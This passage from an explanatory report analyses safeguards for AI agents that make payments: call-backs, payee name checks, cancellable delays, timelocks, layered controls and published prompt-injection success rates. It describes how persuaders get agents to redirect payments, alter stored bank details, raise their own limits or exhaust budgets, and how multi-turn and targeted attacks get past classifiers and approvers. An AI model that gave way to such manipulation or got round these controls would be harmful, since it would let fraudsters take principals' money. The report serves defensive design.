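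The same conditions apply when someone asks to loosen one of the agent's own limits. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, requires biometric confirmation, such as a fingerprint, before a spending limit can rise. *I-HITL* (2026), a test of agent-run wallets, illustrates that a limit is not a hard limit if the agent can reach the channel that confirms changes to it.

### The video call that fooled Arup

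In early 2024, fraudsters targeted an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British design and engineering firm. According to HKU's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024), he received an email about a confidential transaction and at first suspected phishing. He dropped his doubts after joining a video call with people who looked and sounded like his colleagues.

The people on the call, including the chief financial officer, were deepfakes. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee sent the fraudsters $25.6 million in 15 transfers. Dezeen adds that the money went to five bank accounts and that the employee discovered the fraud after raising the matter with headquarters.

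The fraudsters had arranged both the email and the call that seemed to confirm it through a second channel. If the employee had contacted headquarters before the first transfer, using contact details he already had, he would probably have discovered the fraud in time. More realistic video wouldn't have helped the fraudsters then, because they wouldn't have been on that call.

One case can't show how often this kind of fraud succeeds, but an agent would have the same weakness. A persuader's email can include a phone number, a meeting link and a convincing website. An agent that uses any of these to check the request gives the persuader another chance to persuade it. In the printer example, the software chooses the number, so the agent can't make this mistake.

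### Call-back rules

Many companies already tell staff to phone a known number before changing a payee's bank details. The rule is meant to stop business email compromise, in which a criminal impersonates a supplier or manager, or takes over their email account, to redirect a payment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) puts reported losses from this crime at $3 billion for 2025, second only to investment fraud among internet crimes. Victims sent most of the money by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop, and wire transfers are hard to cancel.

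These figures show how much money is at stake, but not how well call-backs work, because they don't compare companies that have the rule with companies that don't. There seems to be no good published estimate of how many frauds the rule prevents.

The likely savings are still large compared with the cost of a phone call. Nacha's *FBI’s IC3 Finds Almost $8.5 Billion Lost to Business Email Compromise* (2025) reports 21,442 complaints and close to $2.8 billion in losses for 2024, or about $130,000 per complaint. If a call costs $10 in staff time, the rule pays for itself by preventing one average loss per 13,000 calls. A few huge frauds probably raise that average, but the rule would still be worthwhile if the typical loss were a tenth as large.

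When human staff apply the rule, they have to remember it and follow it under pressure, which is its weak point. Fraudsters claim that a payment is urgent or secret so that the clerk will skip the call. An enforcement point can hold the change until someone records the supplier's answer, so persuading the agent that there's no time doesn't help the fraudster. But the employee who makes the call can still dial the number in the email because it's easier to find, so the software should display only the stored number.

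### Confirmation of Payee

The UK has automated part of this check. When someone sets up a new payee or changes an existing payee's account details, Confirmation of Payee compares the name they entered with the name on the receiving account. The payer sees whether the names match, nearly match or don't match, and can usually go ahead anyway. The account name comes from the receiving bank's records, which the persuader can't edit.

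The six largest banking groups had widely introduced the service by July 2020. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) estimated the service's effect on the scams it could help prevent, such as fake invoices and impersonation of a chief executive, by comparing scam payments to firms that offered the check with those to firms that did not.

| Period | Estimated effect on the value of scams | Estimated effect on the number of scams |
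|---|---|---|
| Q3 2020 to Q3 2021 | −10% | −35% |
| Q3 2020 to Q4 2021 | −17% | −43% |
| Q3 2020 to Q1 2022 | −16% | −21% |
| Q3 2020 to Q2 2022 | No discernible effect | No discernible effect |

The effect was modest and seems to have faded within two years. Even the early figures may overstate it, because fraudsters who switch to a bank without the check make the service look more effective without committing less fraud. The regulator had found signs of such switching. In 2018 it had forecast that the service could prevent about £150 million of losses a year, but the consumer group Which? later called this an overestimate.

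The Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2021) describes how fraudsters got around the name check. Some told victims to expect a mismatch because the "safe" account was too new to match. Others had victims pay into mule accounts (accounts used to receive stolen money) where the name did match. Once a victim had set up the payee, later payments brought no warning. At the time, banks couldn't run the check in about 10–15% of cases.

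The service did better against accidents. The value of payments that customers sent to the wrong account by mistake fell by 35% in the first full year. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but someone who mistypes an account number doesn't have a fraudster on the phone persuading them to ignore the warning.

For agents, this suggests that a mismatch should block the payment. If the software only reports the mismatch to the agent, a persuader can explain it away, just as fraudsters did with human victims. The software should also check the account against the supplier's name on file, because a persuaded agent might enter whatever name the fraudster gave it and get a match. Blocking every mismatch will stop some honest payments, such as those to a firm whose bank account is in its owner's name. These should be checked by call-back.

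The service has since grown to cover more than 99% of transfers on Faster Payments, the UK's instant payment system, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*. UK losses from invoice scams, including those that redirect payments to a new account, fell to £41.3 million in 2025. Cases fell from 4,721 in 2020 to 2,305 in 2025, Today's Conveyancer reports.

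It's unclear how much of that drop is due to the name check. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) credits the industry's investment in fraud prevention and customer education generally. From October 2024, banks had to reimburse most victims of scams over Faster Payments, which gave them a strong reason to stop more fraud. The deadline for hundreds of smaller firms to adopt the name check fell in the same month, so the two effects are hard to separate.

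Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the value of scams over Faster Payments was about 21% lower after the reimbursement rule took effect than in 2023, and considers the rule a key reason for the drop. The evaluation didn't cover the name check, Confirmation of Payee, so the drop isn't evidence that the check works.

### Delay, absence and nobody to call

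Calling back to confirm a request takes little time if it happens rarely. Suppose a company has 400 suppliers, each sending one invoice a month, and one supplier in 20 changes banks each year. At 15 minutes per call, checking every invoice would take 1,200 hours a year, while checking only the bank changes would take five hours.

Each check still adds a delay, which could be a day or more if the supplier is in another time zone. That's acceptable for a monthly invoice but not for an agent that buys advertising space by the second. Dehghantanha similarly warns that schemes requiring several parties to sign a payment may be too slow for high-frequency transactions. The advertising agent is better off with a fixed list of payees that the company has verified in advance.

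Contacts also go on holiday or change jobs, and a persuader can exploit this. An email might say that the bookkeeper is away and give a number for her deputy. The company should ask each supplier for two contacts at the start and refuse any substitute contact given in a request. NIST likewise requires an alternative for people who can't receive calls or texts.

With a new supplier, there's no stored number to call. An employee can look for one in a company register or on the firm's website, but a fraudster can register a company and build a website too. *AESP* includes a review of first payments among its checks, so someone at least looks at a new payee before any money leaves.

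Sometimes the only person to call is the one trying to persuade the agent. If a customer falsely claims that a parcel never arrived, they will repeat the claim over the phone. The courier's delivery record is a better source because the customer can't change it. Similarly, a dishonest supplier will truthfully confirm its own account number on an inflated invoice, so someone has to compare the invoice with the order.

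For many requests, such as a purchase from an unfamiliar online shop, no independent party can say whether the agent should go ahead. The operator then has to rely on a spending cap or a waiting period, or refuse the request.

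## Delays before an action takes effect

When no independent party can vouch for a request, the operator can still make the agent wait. A cooling-off delay is a fixed wait between a decision and its effect, during which someone can cancel the action. If an agent wants to pay an unfamiliar shop $2,000, a one-day delay gives its owner time to look into the shop. The process works like this:

1. The agent proposes the payment. The enforcement point puts it in a queue with its exact details and a release time, such as 24 hours later.
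2. The software notifies the principal, showing the payee, the amount and the release time.
3. Until then, anyone with authority can cancel. If any detail changes, the clock restarts.
4. If nobody cancels, the software makes the payment.

When a delay ends, the action goes through unless someone has objected, whereas a confirmation gate that fails closed blocks the action until someone approves it. *Right to History* (2026), a design for software that controls and records agents' actions, requires a person to approve each held action and treats a timeout as a refusal. With a delay, the principal doesn't have to do anything when the action is legitimate, but there is no protection if nobody looks.

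The notice has to reach a person through a channel the agent can't edit, or a persuader could get an email assistant to archive the notice. The agent must also have no control over the clock or the queue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly recommends that mechanisms for stopping an agent operate outside the agent's own reasoning.

### Which actions should wait

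An operator can delay every action of one type, such as every bank transfer, or delay only actions that match a trigger, such as a new payee, a large sum or a request to raise one of the agent's limits. Delaying every action of a type leaves a persuader no trigger to avoid, but it also slows rent and other routine payments.

A persuader can try to avoid triggering the delay. If only the first payment to a new payee has to wait, they can ask for $5, wait out the delay, and then ask for $5,000. The delay should therefore also apply to the first large payment. Increases to a limit need a delay too, since otherwise someone could persuade the agent's owner to raise the spending cap and then empty the account within minutes. Lowering a limit can take effect immediately.

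The length of the delay can vary too. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025), which classifies software agents that help people explore data, separates fixed delays from ones the agent calculates. For a backstop, ordinary code should calculate the delay, for example by adding a day for every $10,000, because a persuaded agent would probably choose a short one.

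### Why waiting helps against persuasion

People trying to persuade someone often claim there is no time to think. Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a literature review for the UK's payments regulator, lists susceptibility to being rushed as one of four main weaknesses that payment fraudsters exploit. It suggests slowing risky payments so people can deliberate. It also warns that less research exists on whether such measures work outside experiments, and that some well-known behavioural interventions have had only small effects.

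A language model won't calm down overnight as a person might. If the software waits 24 hours and then asks the same agent to confirm a payment, the agent will reread the same persuasive conversation and probably give the same answer. The delay helps only if someone else uses it to judge the request without the persuader present. That reviewer could be the principal, or a fresh model given the payment request and the company's records but not the conversation.

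A delay also gives the persuader more time. In the Wall Street Journal's shop, a one-day hold on price changes would have given the people in charge a chance to cancel them, but it would also have given the reporters another day to try to persuade the shopkeeping agent and its AI manager. Neither agent should therefore be able to release a held action early.

### How many bad actions a hold catches

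Suppose someone notices a bad action after m hours on average, and that the chance of noticing it in the next hour stays the same however long it has gone unnoticed. A hold of H hours then catches this share of bad actions:

P(cancelled in time) = 1 − e^(−H/m)

With an average of 12 hours, a 24-hour hold catches 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%. A second day raises this to 98%. The result depends heavily on how quickly people notice:

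| Length of hold | Noticed after 12 hours on average | After 3 days on average | After 30 days on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 24 hours | 86% | 28% | 3% |
| 48 hours | 98% | 49% | 6% |
| 96 hours | Over 99% | 74% | 12% |

Some deceptions last far longer than any practical hold. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, says that victims of romance and investment scams typically take a long time to realise and report the fraud. If 70% of bad actions are discovered after 12 hours on average and the other 30% after 30 days, a 24-hour hold catches about 62% of them.

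The chance that someone notices a bad action during the delay also depends on when the delay falls. If a persuader gets the agent to queue a payment at 6 p.m. on Friday, a 24-hour hold ends on Saturday evening, before anyone at an office that closes for the weekend can stop the payment. Counting only working hours towards the hold solves this, but it makes legitimate payments wait longer.

The formula also assumes that somebody reads every notice and that nobody waives the hold. Let r be the share of bad actions whose notice reaches someone who would recognise the problem, and w the share for which the persuader obtains a waiver. If the two are independent:

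P(cancelled in time) = r × (1 − w) × (1 − e^(−H/m))

If r is 50% and w is 20%, the 24-hour hold catches 35% of bad actions instead of 86%. Extending the hold to a week raises that to only 40%, so the operator would gain more from better notices and fewer waivers. An r of 50% may be too high, given how often people approved harmful requests in the studies of confirmation gates.

A request to waive the delay needs more scrutiny than an ordinary payment because fraudulent requests are more likely to be "urgent". Suppose 1,000 payments go into the queue, two of them fraudulent. If 5% of the honest payments need early release and the persuaders behind both fraudulent payments also ask for it, there are about 52 waiver requests. About one in 26 of those is fraudulent, compared with one in 500 payments overall. Someone other than the agent should grant waivers, after confirming with a known contact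 where there is one.

### The UK's power to delay suspicious payments

Banks have more experience with delays than agent developers do. Since 30 October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have been able to hold a suspicious outgoing payment for up to four business days. *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, sets out the conditions.

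To delay a payment, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer by the end of the next business day after receiving the order. Those grounds need an objective factual basis, and an unusual payment isn't automatically suspicious. The bank may use the time only to contact the payer or others, such as the police, and must pay as soon as it has established that it should. It normally has to tell the payer about the delay and the reason. It also has to cover interest and charges that the delay causes, such as a late-payment fee, but not wider losses such as a missed investment.

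A delay that begins only when the bank becomes suspicious is more targeted than a fixed cooling-off delay, and somebody investigates each delayed payment instead of just waiting for an objection. But a persuaded agent paying a plausible invoice from its usual account may not look suspicious, so the delay may never begin. Larger businesses can also agree with their bank that the rules won't apply to them, so a company that gives an agent access to its account should check its contract.

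There seem to be no official figures on how much fraud the power has prevented or how many legitimate payments it has delayed. The FCA planned to collect data from firms and expects them to record the length, value and outcome of delays. Frontier Economics included the power as background in its 2026 evaluation of UK scam policies but did not assess it. The evaluation measured a fall in scam losses, but the reimbursement rule took effect in the same month as the power, so the fall doesn't show what the delays achieved.

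Frontier Economics found that stronger fraud controls in general seem to have added friction for honest customers, mainly on riskier payments such as those involving crypto or foreign accounts. It found limited evidence of wider harm, and use of the UK's instant payment system kept growing. In the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), 83% of UK adults said they were happy to accept "slight delays" for security. People may be less willing to accept a delay of four business days when a house purchase depends on the payment.

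### Singapore's 24-hour hold

*Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025), a press release from the Association of Banks in Singapore (ABS), describes a rule that the country's major banks use for accounts holding at least S$50,000. If a digital payment would bring the total leaving the account in 24 hours to more than half its balance, the bank holds that payment and all later ones for 24 hours, or rejects them.

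The bank notifies the customer immediately, and the customer can cancel through the app, website or contact centre. Otherwise, the bank releases the money after 24 hours. ABS calls the wait a "cognitive break" for people who authorised a payment because of a scam.

A customer who urgently needs the money to move can verify the payment with the bank, for instance at a branch or by phone. This stops a thief who has only the customer's password, but it doesn't stop a fraudster the customer still believes, because the customer will confirm the payment. Customers can't opt out of the safeguard altogether, according to *Shared Responsibility Framework*, a help page from OCBC, one of the banks, so a fraudster at least can't talk someone into switching it off beforehand.

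Standing instructions and payments to recognised billing organisations are exempt from the delay, so routine bills can be paid without waiting. An operator who gives an agent the same exemption should limit it to payments under the company's own customer numbers. Otherwise, someone could persuade the agent to pay another customer's electricity bill.

The hold has annoyed some customers. Fintech News Singapore reports that one wrote to a newspaper to question a hold on a transfer to their own account at another bank, and another urged banks not to slow genuine payments. Banks can't verify who owns an account at another institution, so they can't simply exempt transfers to a customer's own account elsewhere.

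ABS says the major banks' security measures averted S$78 million in scam losses in the first seven months of 2025. That figure covers all their measures and predates the hold, so it isn't evidence that the hold works.

The threshold would also miss most losses from an agent with a modest budget. A persuader could take S$50,000 from a S$100,000 account in one day without crossing it, and an account holding S$40,000 isn't covered. An operator would need to use its own software to set a much lower threshold for an agent.

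### Timelocks on blockchain contracts

Some blockchain programs, known as smart contracts, hold money and follow rules that their managers can change. A timelock is a contract that delays such changes. A manager submits the change, the contract publishes it with the earliest time it can take effect, and nobody can execute it before then. In many designs, a designated person can cancel it during the delay.

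Nobody can use persuasion to bypass a correctly written timelock unless its developers included a way to waive the delay. The delay is especially valuable on a blockchain, where transfers are normally final. Because the change is published before it takes effect, people who distrust it can withdraw their money first, but somebody has to read and understand it.

A timelock also delays urgent repairs. If developers find a security flaw in the contract, a thief could drain it during a two-day wait for the fix. One solution is to let a small group pause the contract immediately but not move money. The same arrangement suits an agent's queue, where many people could be allowed to cancel an action but very few to release one early.

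### What waiting costs an agent

It's hard to find any test of a cancellable delay on AI agents, in a product or in research, so any account of the drawbacks has to rely on reasoning and related work. The most obvious is that an offer may expire during the delay. A fare may rise, a hotel may fill up, or a seller may sell the item to another buyer.

Delays also add up when each step depends on the one before. If five steps in a task each need a 24-hour hold, the task takes at least five days. The wait is shorter if the agent knows all five steps in advance and queues them together, or if the operator delays only the step that commits the money.

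A delay can also confuse the other party. Firms told the FCA that a merchant who hasn't received an expected payment may assume the buyer cancelled and withhold the goods, even though the money arrives days later. An agent should tell the seller when to expect payment and check that the order still stands before the money leaves.

Agents lose less time if they can do other work while they wait. The software in *Right to History* lets an agent continue with actions that don't need a hold. It also immediately reserves part of the agent's resource budget for each held action, so that several queued actions can't all rely on the same allowance. If a person rejects the action or never answers, the software keeps 20% of the reserved amount to cover processing the request. A persuader could exploit this deduction by getting the agent to queue junk, since five rejected requests use as much of the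 budget as one completed action of the same size.

When agents lose less by waiting, people may also have more notices to read. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that put questions to a busy person. An agent with other useful work loses less by waiting for an answer, so it does best to ask sooner. In at least 88% of the settings in one set of calculations, an extra unit of such work raised the expected number of questions the person answered. The paper doesn't study holds, but an agent that loses little by waiting might queue actions just as readily, which would give the principal more notices to check.

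A delay is worth its cost when the expected saving from fraud exceeds the cost of waiting:

q × d × L > c

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on the chance that an action is fraudulent, the chance that the delay catches it, the loss if it goes through, and the average cost of waiting. Suppose one action in 1,000 is fraudulent and a delay catches 86% of those. Delaying payment of a $5,000 invoice due in 30 days saves $4.30 on average and costs almost nothing. Delaying the purchase of a $400 flight saves 34 cents on average, but a one-in-ten chance that the fare rises by $60 makes the average cost $6.

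The same comparison suggests which other actions should wait:

| Action | Cost of a 24-hour wait | Delay it? |
|---|---|---|
| First payment to a supplier, due in 30 days | Almost none | Yes |
| Raising the agent's spending cap | A day at the old cap | Yes |
| Permanently deleting old records | A day's storage | Yes |
| Booking a flight at today's fare | The fare may rise | No, use a spending cap and approval |
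| Answering a customer's question | An annoyed customer | A minute at most |
| Cancelling a fraudulent transfer | Possibly the whole amount | No |

An agent can sometimes avoid the drawbacks of a delay by taking the reversible part of an action immediately and delaying only the irreversible part. It might reserve a hotel room with free cancellation now and wait a day before paying a non-refundable deposit on the conference hall next door. If someone cancels the deposit during the wait, the agent can also cancel the room.

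## What the safeguards add up to, and what they cost in helpfulness

Most operators will combine several of these safeguards. To estimate what persuaders can still take from an agent behind all of them, an operator can multiply the number of attempts by the share that get through and the size of each loss:

Expected loss = N × p × (m₁ × m₂ × …) × c

N is the number of manipulation attempts, and p is the share that persuade the agent. Each m is the share of the remaining attempts that a later layer misses, and c is the most that one successful attempt can take.

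### A refund agent with a cap and a gate

Suppose persuaders make 10,000 attempts a month on a shop's refund agent, 2% of them succeed, and software limits each refund to $50. With no other safeguard, the shop should expect 200 successful attempts and a loss of at most $10,000 a month.

The shop sets the cap on each refund, but persuaders decide how often to try, and their success rate, p, can jump if one of them finds a better story and shares it. If the new story works 60% of the time, the same 10,000 attempts cost the shop $300,000. The shop therefore also needs a ceiling on total refunds, like the one for the fleet of 200 purchasing agents.

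A $50 cap also blocks refunds to honest customers who are owed more. The shop can add a confirmation gate above the cap, so that a person reviews larger refunds. The table assumes that the shop receives 50,000 honest refund requests a month, that each review takes two minutes, and that refunds follow the same pattern as the purchases in the earlier example, with half under $40 and a few far larger.

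| Largest refund the agent can issue alone | Expected monthly loss from those refunds | Honest customers who wait | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $4,000 | 37,800 | 1,260 hours |
| $50 | $10,000 | 20,600 | 690 hours |
| $100 | $20,000 | 9,000 | 300 hours |
| $200 | $40,000 | 2,700 | 90 hours |

With a $50 limit, two in five honest customers have to wait, and the reviews take more than four full-time employees. At $30 an hour, their wages cost about $20,600 a month, twice the expected fraud. Raising the limit to $100 adds $10,000 in fraud but saves about $11,600 in wages, and 11,600 fewer customers have to wait.

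The gate also lets persuaders get more than $50. If the approver accepts half of fraudulent requests, a persuader who asks for $200 gets $100 on average. The shop can remove this incentive with a second ceiling, equal to $50 divided by the approver's miss rate (the share of fraudulent requests the approver accepts). In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw only a short description accepted 55% of harmful requests, which would put the second ceiling at about $90. People with the best display accepted 24%, which would put it at about $200. Above the second ceiling, the shop needs stronger evidence than an approver's opinion, such as the courier's delivery record.

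### One story can fool several layers

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. Only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three, but only if the layers fail independently. Suppose instead that one attack in 20 uses an unusually convincing story, which each layer misses 90% of the time, and that each layer misses 5.8% of the other attacks. Each layer's average miss rate is still 10%, but about one attack in 27 now gets past all three.

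Persuaders will also reuse a story that works. If they all switch to the convincing story, 73% of attacks get through, even though the layers haven't changed.

The formula still works if each miss rate is measured on attempts that got past the earlier layers. An operator who tests an approver on a random sample of attacks will probably underestimate how much it misses, because the attacks that reach it have already fooled the agent.

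Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers shows such an overlap. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but would have stopped about 16 if they and the classifier had failed independently. Nobody was trying to persuade the testers or the classifier, so perhaps some commands just looked less dangerous than others, which is an effect a persuader would try to create.

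Safeguards are most likely to fail together when they all depend on what the persuader says. Checks in ordinary code don't depend on that, but they can still share a weakness if they use the same records. If a persuader gets the agent to change a supplier's stored bank details, code that compares a payment with those details will find a match, and the approver will see the wrong account shown as the usual one.

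Jing argues that fixed rules and language models tend to miss different attacks. A model might detect a dangerous command in an unfamiliar form that a rule may miss, but a claim of authority may sway the model and has no effect on the rule. This is a reason to combine the two, although Jing hasn't tested doing so.

### Several layers tested together

Jing, an independent researcher, tested several enforced layers together in the 2026 preprint comparing prompts with enforcement. The test assumes that an attacker fully controls what the agent proposes, so p is 1 and only the later layers can help. Jing tried 117 dangerous commands, all written to evade the rules, against increasingly complete versions of the system.

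| Protection | Attacks that succeeded, of 117 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 98.3% |
| A gate that checks commands against rules | 51 | 43.6% |
| The full approval system | 36 | 30.8% |
| The full approval system plus a sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that had got past everything else, a miss rate of 25%. It limits which files a command can affect, whatever the command is for.

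The sandbox also caused all the false denials. The complete system refused six of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1% (95% interval 5.2% to 22.2%). Jing traces these refusals to a mismatch between the folders the gate allowed and those the sandbox allowed. An operator could probably avoid some of them by allowing the same folders in both.

The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing also ran the relevant commands in the real sandbox, where five of the 66 that gave a usable result (7.6%) had an effect. None of those five was among the cases the simulation predicted. The two rates are close, but the simulation was a poor guide to which attacks would succeed.

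Jing separately tested bound approvals against 31 attacks that tampered with an approved action or its approval. Rechecking the exact file just before running it raised the share of attacks blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. The same check stopped none of the 117 attacks in the table because it covers only changes made after approval.

By comparison, the three language models that Jing only told to seek approval allowed 78.1% of dangerous operations. Jing counts a request for confirmation as permission because it assumes a persuaded agent would approve its own request, so the rate would be lower if a person answered. The models were also inconsistent. Given the same case five times, they gave the same answer every time in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

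One person designed the system, wrote the attacks and scored the results, all on a single Windows computer, so other systems may perform quite differently. Jing's tests also exposed four bugs that design reviews had missed, including one that let the agent use an approval twice. Operators should attack their own layers in the same way before relying on an estimate of how much those layers stop.

### Refusals, interruptions and output

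How much a safeguard reduces an agent's helpfulness depends heavily on its design. On AgentDojo, some permission systems barely reduced the number of completed tasks, while an adapted version of CaMeL cut it by more than half.

Most of the figures on interruptions come from Anthropic's auto mode. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic also reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. If auto mode caused the whole increase, these users had been producing 20% fewer pull requests when they approved commands by hand than they would have with auto mode (1 − 1/1.25 = 20%).

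That is probably too high. Anthropic sells the product, and the users who chose auto mode may already have been more productive or had more work that suited it. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure their size or quality. The ninefold figure is weaker evidence of usefulness, because auto mode is meant to reduce interruptions and an agent can work for hours without producing anything useful.

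A classifier also interrupts people, though less often. At Gusto, a business software company that Vorwerck interviewed, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one denial. Gusto's staff take this as a sign that the classifier is working. The figure doesn't separate correct denials from mistaken ones, so it doesn't measure how much legitimate work the classifier delayed.

Agents may also be less useful without limits that people trust, because people won't delegate to them. In the survey PYMNTS reported, 50% of Americans had bought something with help from AI, about twice the share of consumers who would let an agent both shop and pay. Enforceable limits might narrow that gap, but no survey seems to test this.

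### Whether better models remove the need

Some recent models are much harder to manipulate with planted instructions. In July 2026, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. The attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against the latest Claude models without added safeguards, and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. With each company's automatic reviewer switched on, the rates were zero for the Claude models and 5.83% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

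Claude Opus 5, one of those models, also did well in other tests. Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a single injection attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, down from 0.5% for the previous Opus model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's own software.

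ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying that injection attacks succeed about zero percent of the time when the company combines a well-trained model, injection detectors and auto mode. This is good news for operators, but it supports layering safeguards, since auto mode is itself one of the layers.

At a success rate of 0.09%, a million attempts produce 900 successes. A $50 cap on each limits the total loss to $45,000, compared with up to $4.5 million if each could take $5,000. An attacker needs about 770 independent attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

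The true rate is also uncertain. Three Claude models faced 720 attempts each, so 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160. Even if every attempt were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.01% and 0.3%, or roughly 110 to 3,300 successes per million.

The attempts weren't independent, because Trajectory Labs repeated each scenario ten times. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of attacks in security testing may be the same attack repeated. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. If the ten repeats of each scenario always gave the same result, there would effectively be only 72 attempts, and the rate could be as high as 4%.

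Trajectory Labs had also tuned its attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the comparison. A persuader targeting Opus 5 would tune their attacks on Opus 5. About a month later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger tried a targeted attack on Claude Code in auto mode, the setting that had scored zero. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that it succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time, on a small sample.

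GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate depended heavily on the attacks used to test it. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that the model failed on only 0.05% of direct attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. Its failure rate in the Trajectory Labs test was about 380 times as high. OpenAI had trained the model against GPT-Red's attacks, and the two tests used different kinds of injection.

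### Results since July 2026

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every reported prompt injection test. But it refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model tested. A model can therefore get better at ignoring planted instructions without getting better at refusing malicious users.

According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that the model was 97.13% robust to indirect injection, in which the attack is hidden in content an agent reads. That would leave a failure rate of 2.87%.

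| Model and test | Attacks that succeeded | Successes per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-Red's direct attacks | 0.05% | 500 |
| Latest Claude models, Trajectory Labs | 0.09% | 900 |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan, one attempt | 0.2% | 2,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's figure for indirect injection | 2.87% | 28,700 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Trajectory Labs | 19.03% | 190,300 |

The tests differ too much to rank the models, but an operator choosing a value of p could justify almost any number in the middle column.

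Tests of a wider range of models give higher rates. In *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark that includes some old models, a model acting as judge counted 19.6% of attacks as successful on average. Attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5 (26.3%) than against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano (8.4%). In November, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, against one fixed attack. Success rates ranged from zero to 45.4%. A short prompt telling the worst model to ignore instructions in tool outputs cut its rate to 4.6%. Reflection AI cautions that a model that resisted this attack every time could still fail against others.

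The number of attempts also matters. Gray Swan's automated attacker made up to 200 attempts in each scenario against Beam, Reflection AI's model. Individual injections rarely worked, but the attacker eventually succeeded in most scenarios. On the Gray Swan benchmark that Schneier discusses, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

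Repeated attempts help an attacker less than they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Independent attempts would have reached 38% for ten and 99% for 100. Attacks apparently succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others, so an operator should find out which tasks are vulnerable.

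Newer models aren't always more resistant. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that model's safety documentation, thezvi notes some backsliding on prompt injection, probably because Anthropic had removed some of the relevant training. An operator who had dropped its spending caps because an earlier model scored well would have become more exposed just by upgrading.

Many companies will also run agents on cheaper models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 resists prompt injection better than earlier Haiku models but less well than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic designed Haiku for quick, repetitive work, which might well include refunds.

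### Lies that contain no instruction

Prompt injection tests measure whether an agent obeys instructions from someone with no authority to give them. But a customer who falsely reports a missing parcel, or a fraudster who announces a supplier's new bank account, may make a false statement that would be ordinary if it were true, without giving any such instruction.

Take the earlier figures for call-backs, $10 a call and $130,000 a fraud. Suppose one change of bank details in 100 is fraudulent and a call always exposes the fraud. The call is worth making if:

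0.01 × p × $130,000 > $10

This puts the threshold for p at about 0.8%. If the Trajectory Labs result of 0.09% applied here, the company could save money by cancelling the call-backs. But a well-forged email looks the same as a real one, so an agent that accepts genuine changes will also accept most good forgeries. For this fraud, p may be close to 100%, and a more capable model can't lower it much without a reliable source for the account number.

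Persuaders who talk to an agent directly can also build up a story over several messages. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* covers tests of 15 models from five companies. Single-message attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time against GPT-5.4, while attacks spread over a conversation succeeded 24.7% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 3.6% and 16.2%. These models are older than the ones Trajectory Labs tested, and three Amazon models did better in the longer conversations. Cisco concludes that if no model can withstand repeated attempts, protection has to come from outside the model.

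Better models can still justify looser limits. If p at the refund shop really fell from 2% to 0.1%, the shop could let the agent issue refunds of up to $200 and expect to lose at most $2,000 a month on them. Only 2,700 honest customers would then have to wait, instead of 20,600. Before raising the limit, the shop would need to measure p with lying customers, because a low injection rate is weak evidence of how the agent handles them.

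### Limits that vary with the stakes

Tight limits can remove the reason to use an agent. Vorwerck argues that when sessions last for hours or run in parallel, a person who reviews every command becomes the bottleneck. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told her that he started an agent at 10 p.m. and it finished at 5 a.m., leaving three pull requests for him. A gate that needed his approval at 10:15 would have left the agent idle overnight.

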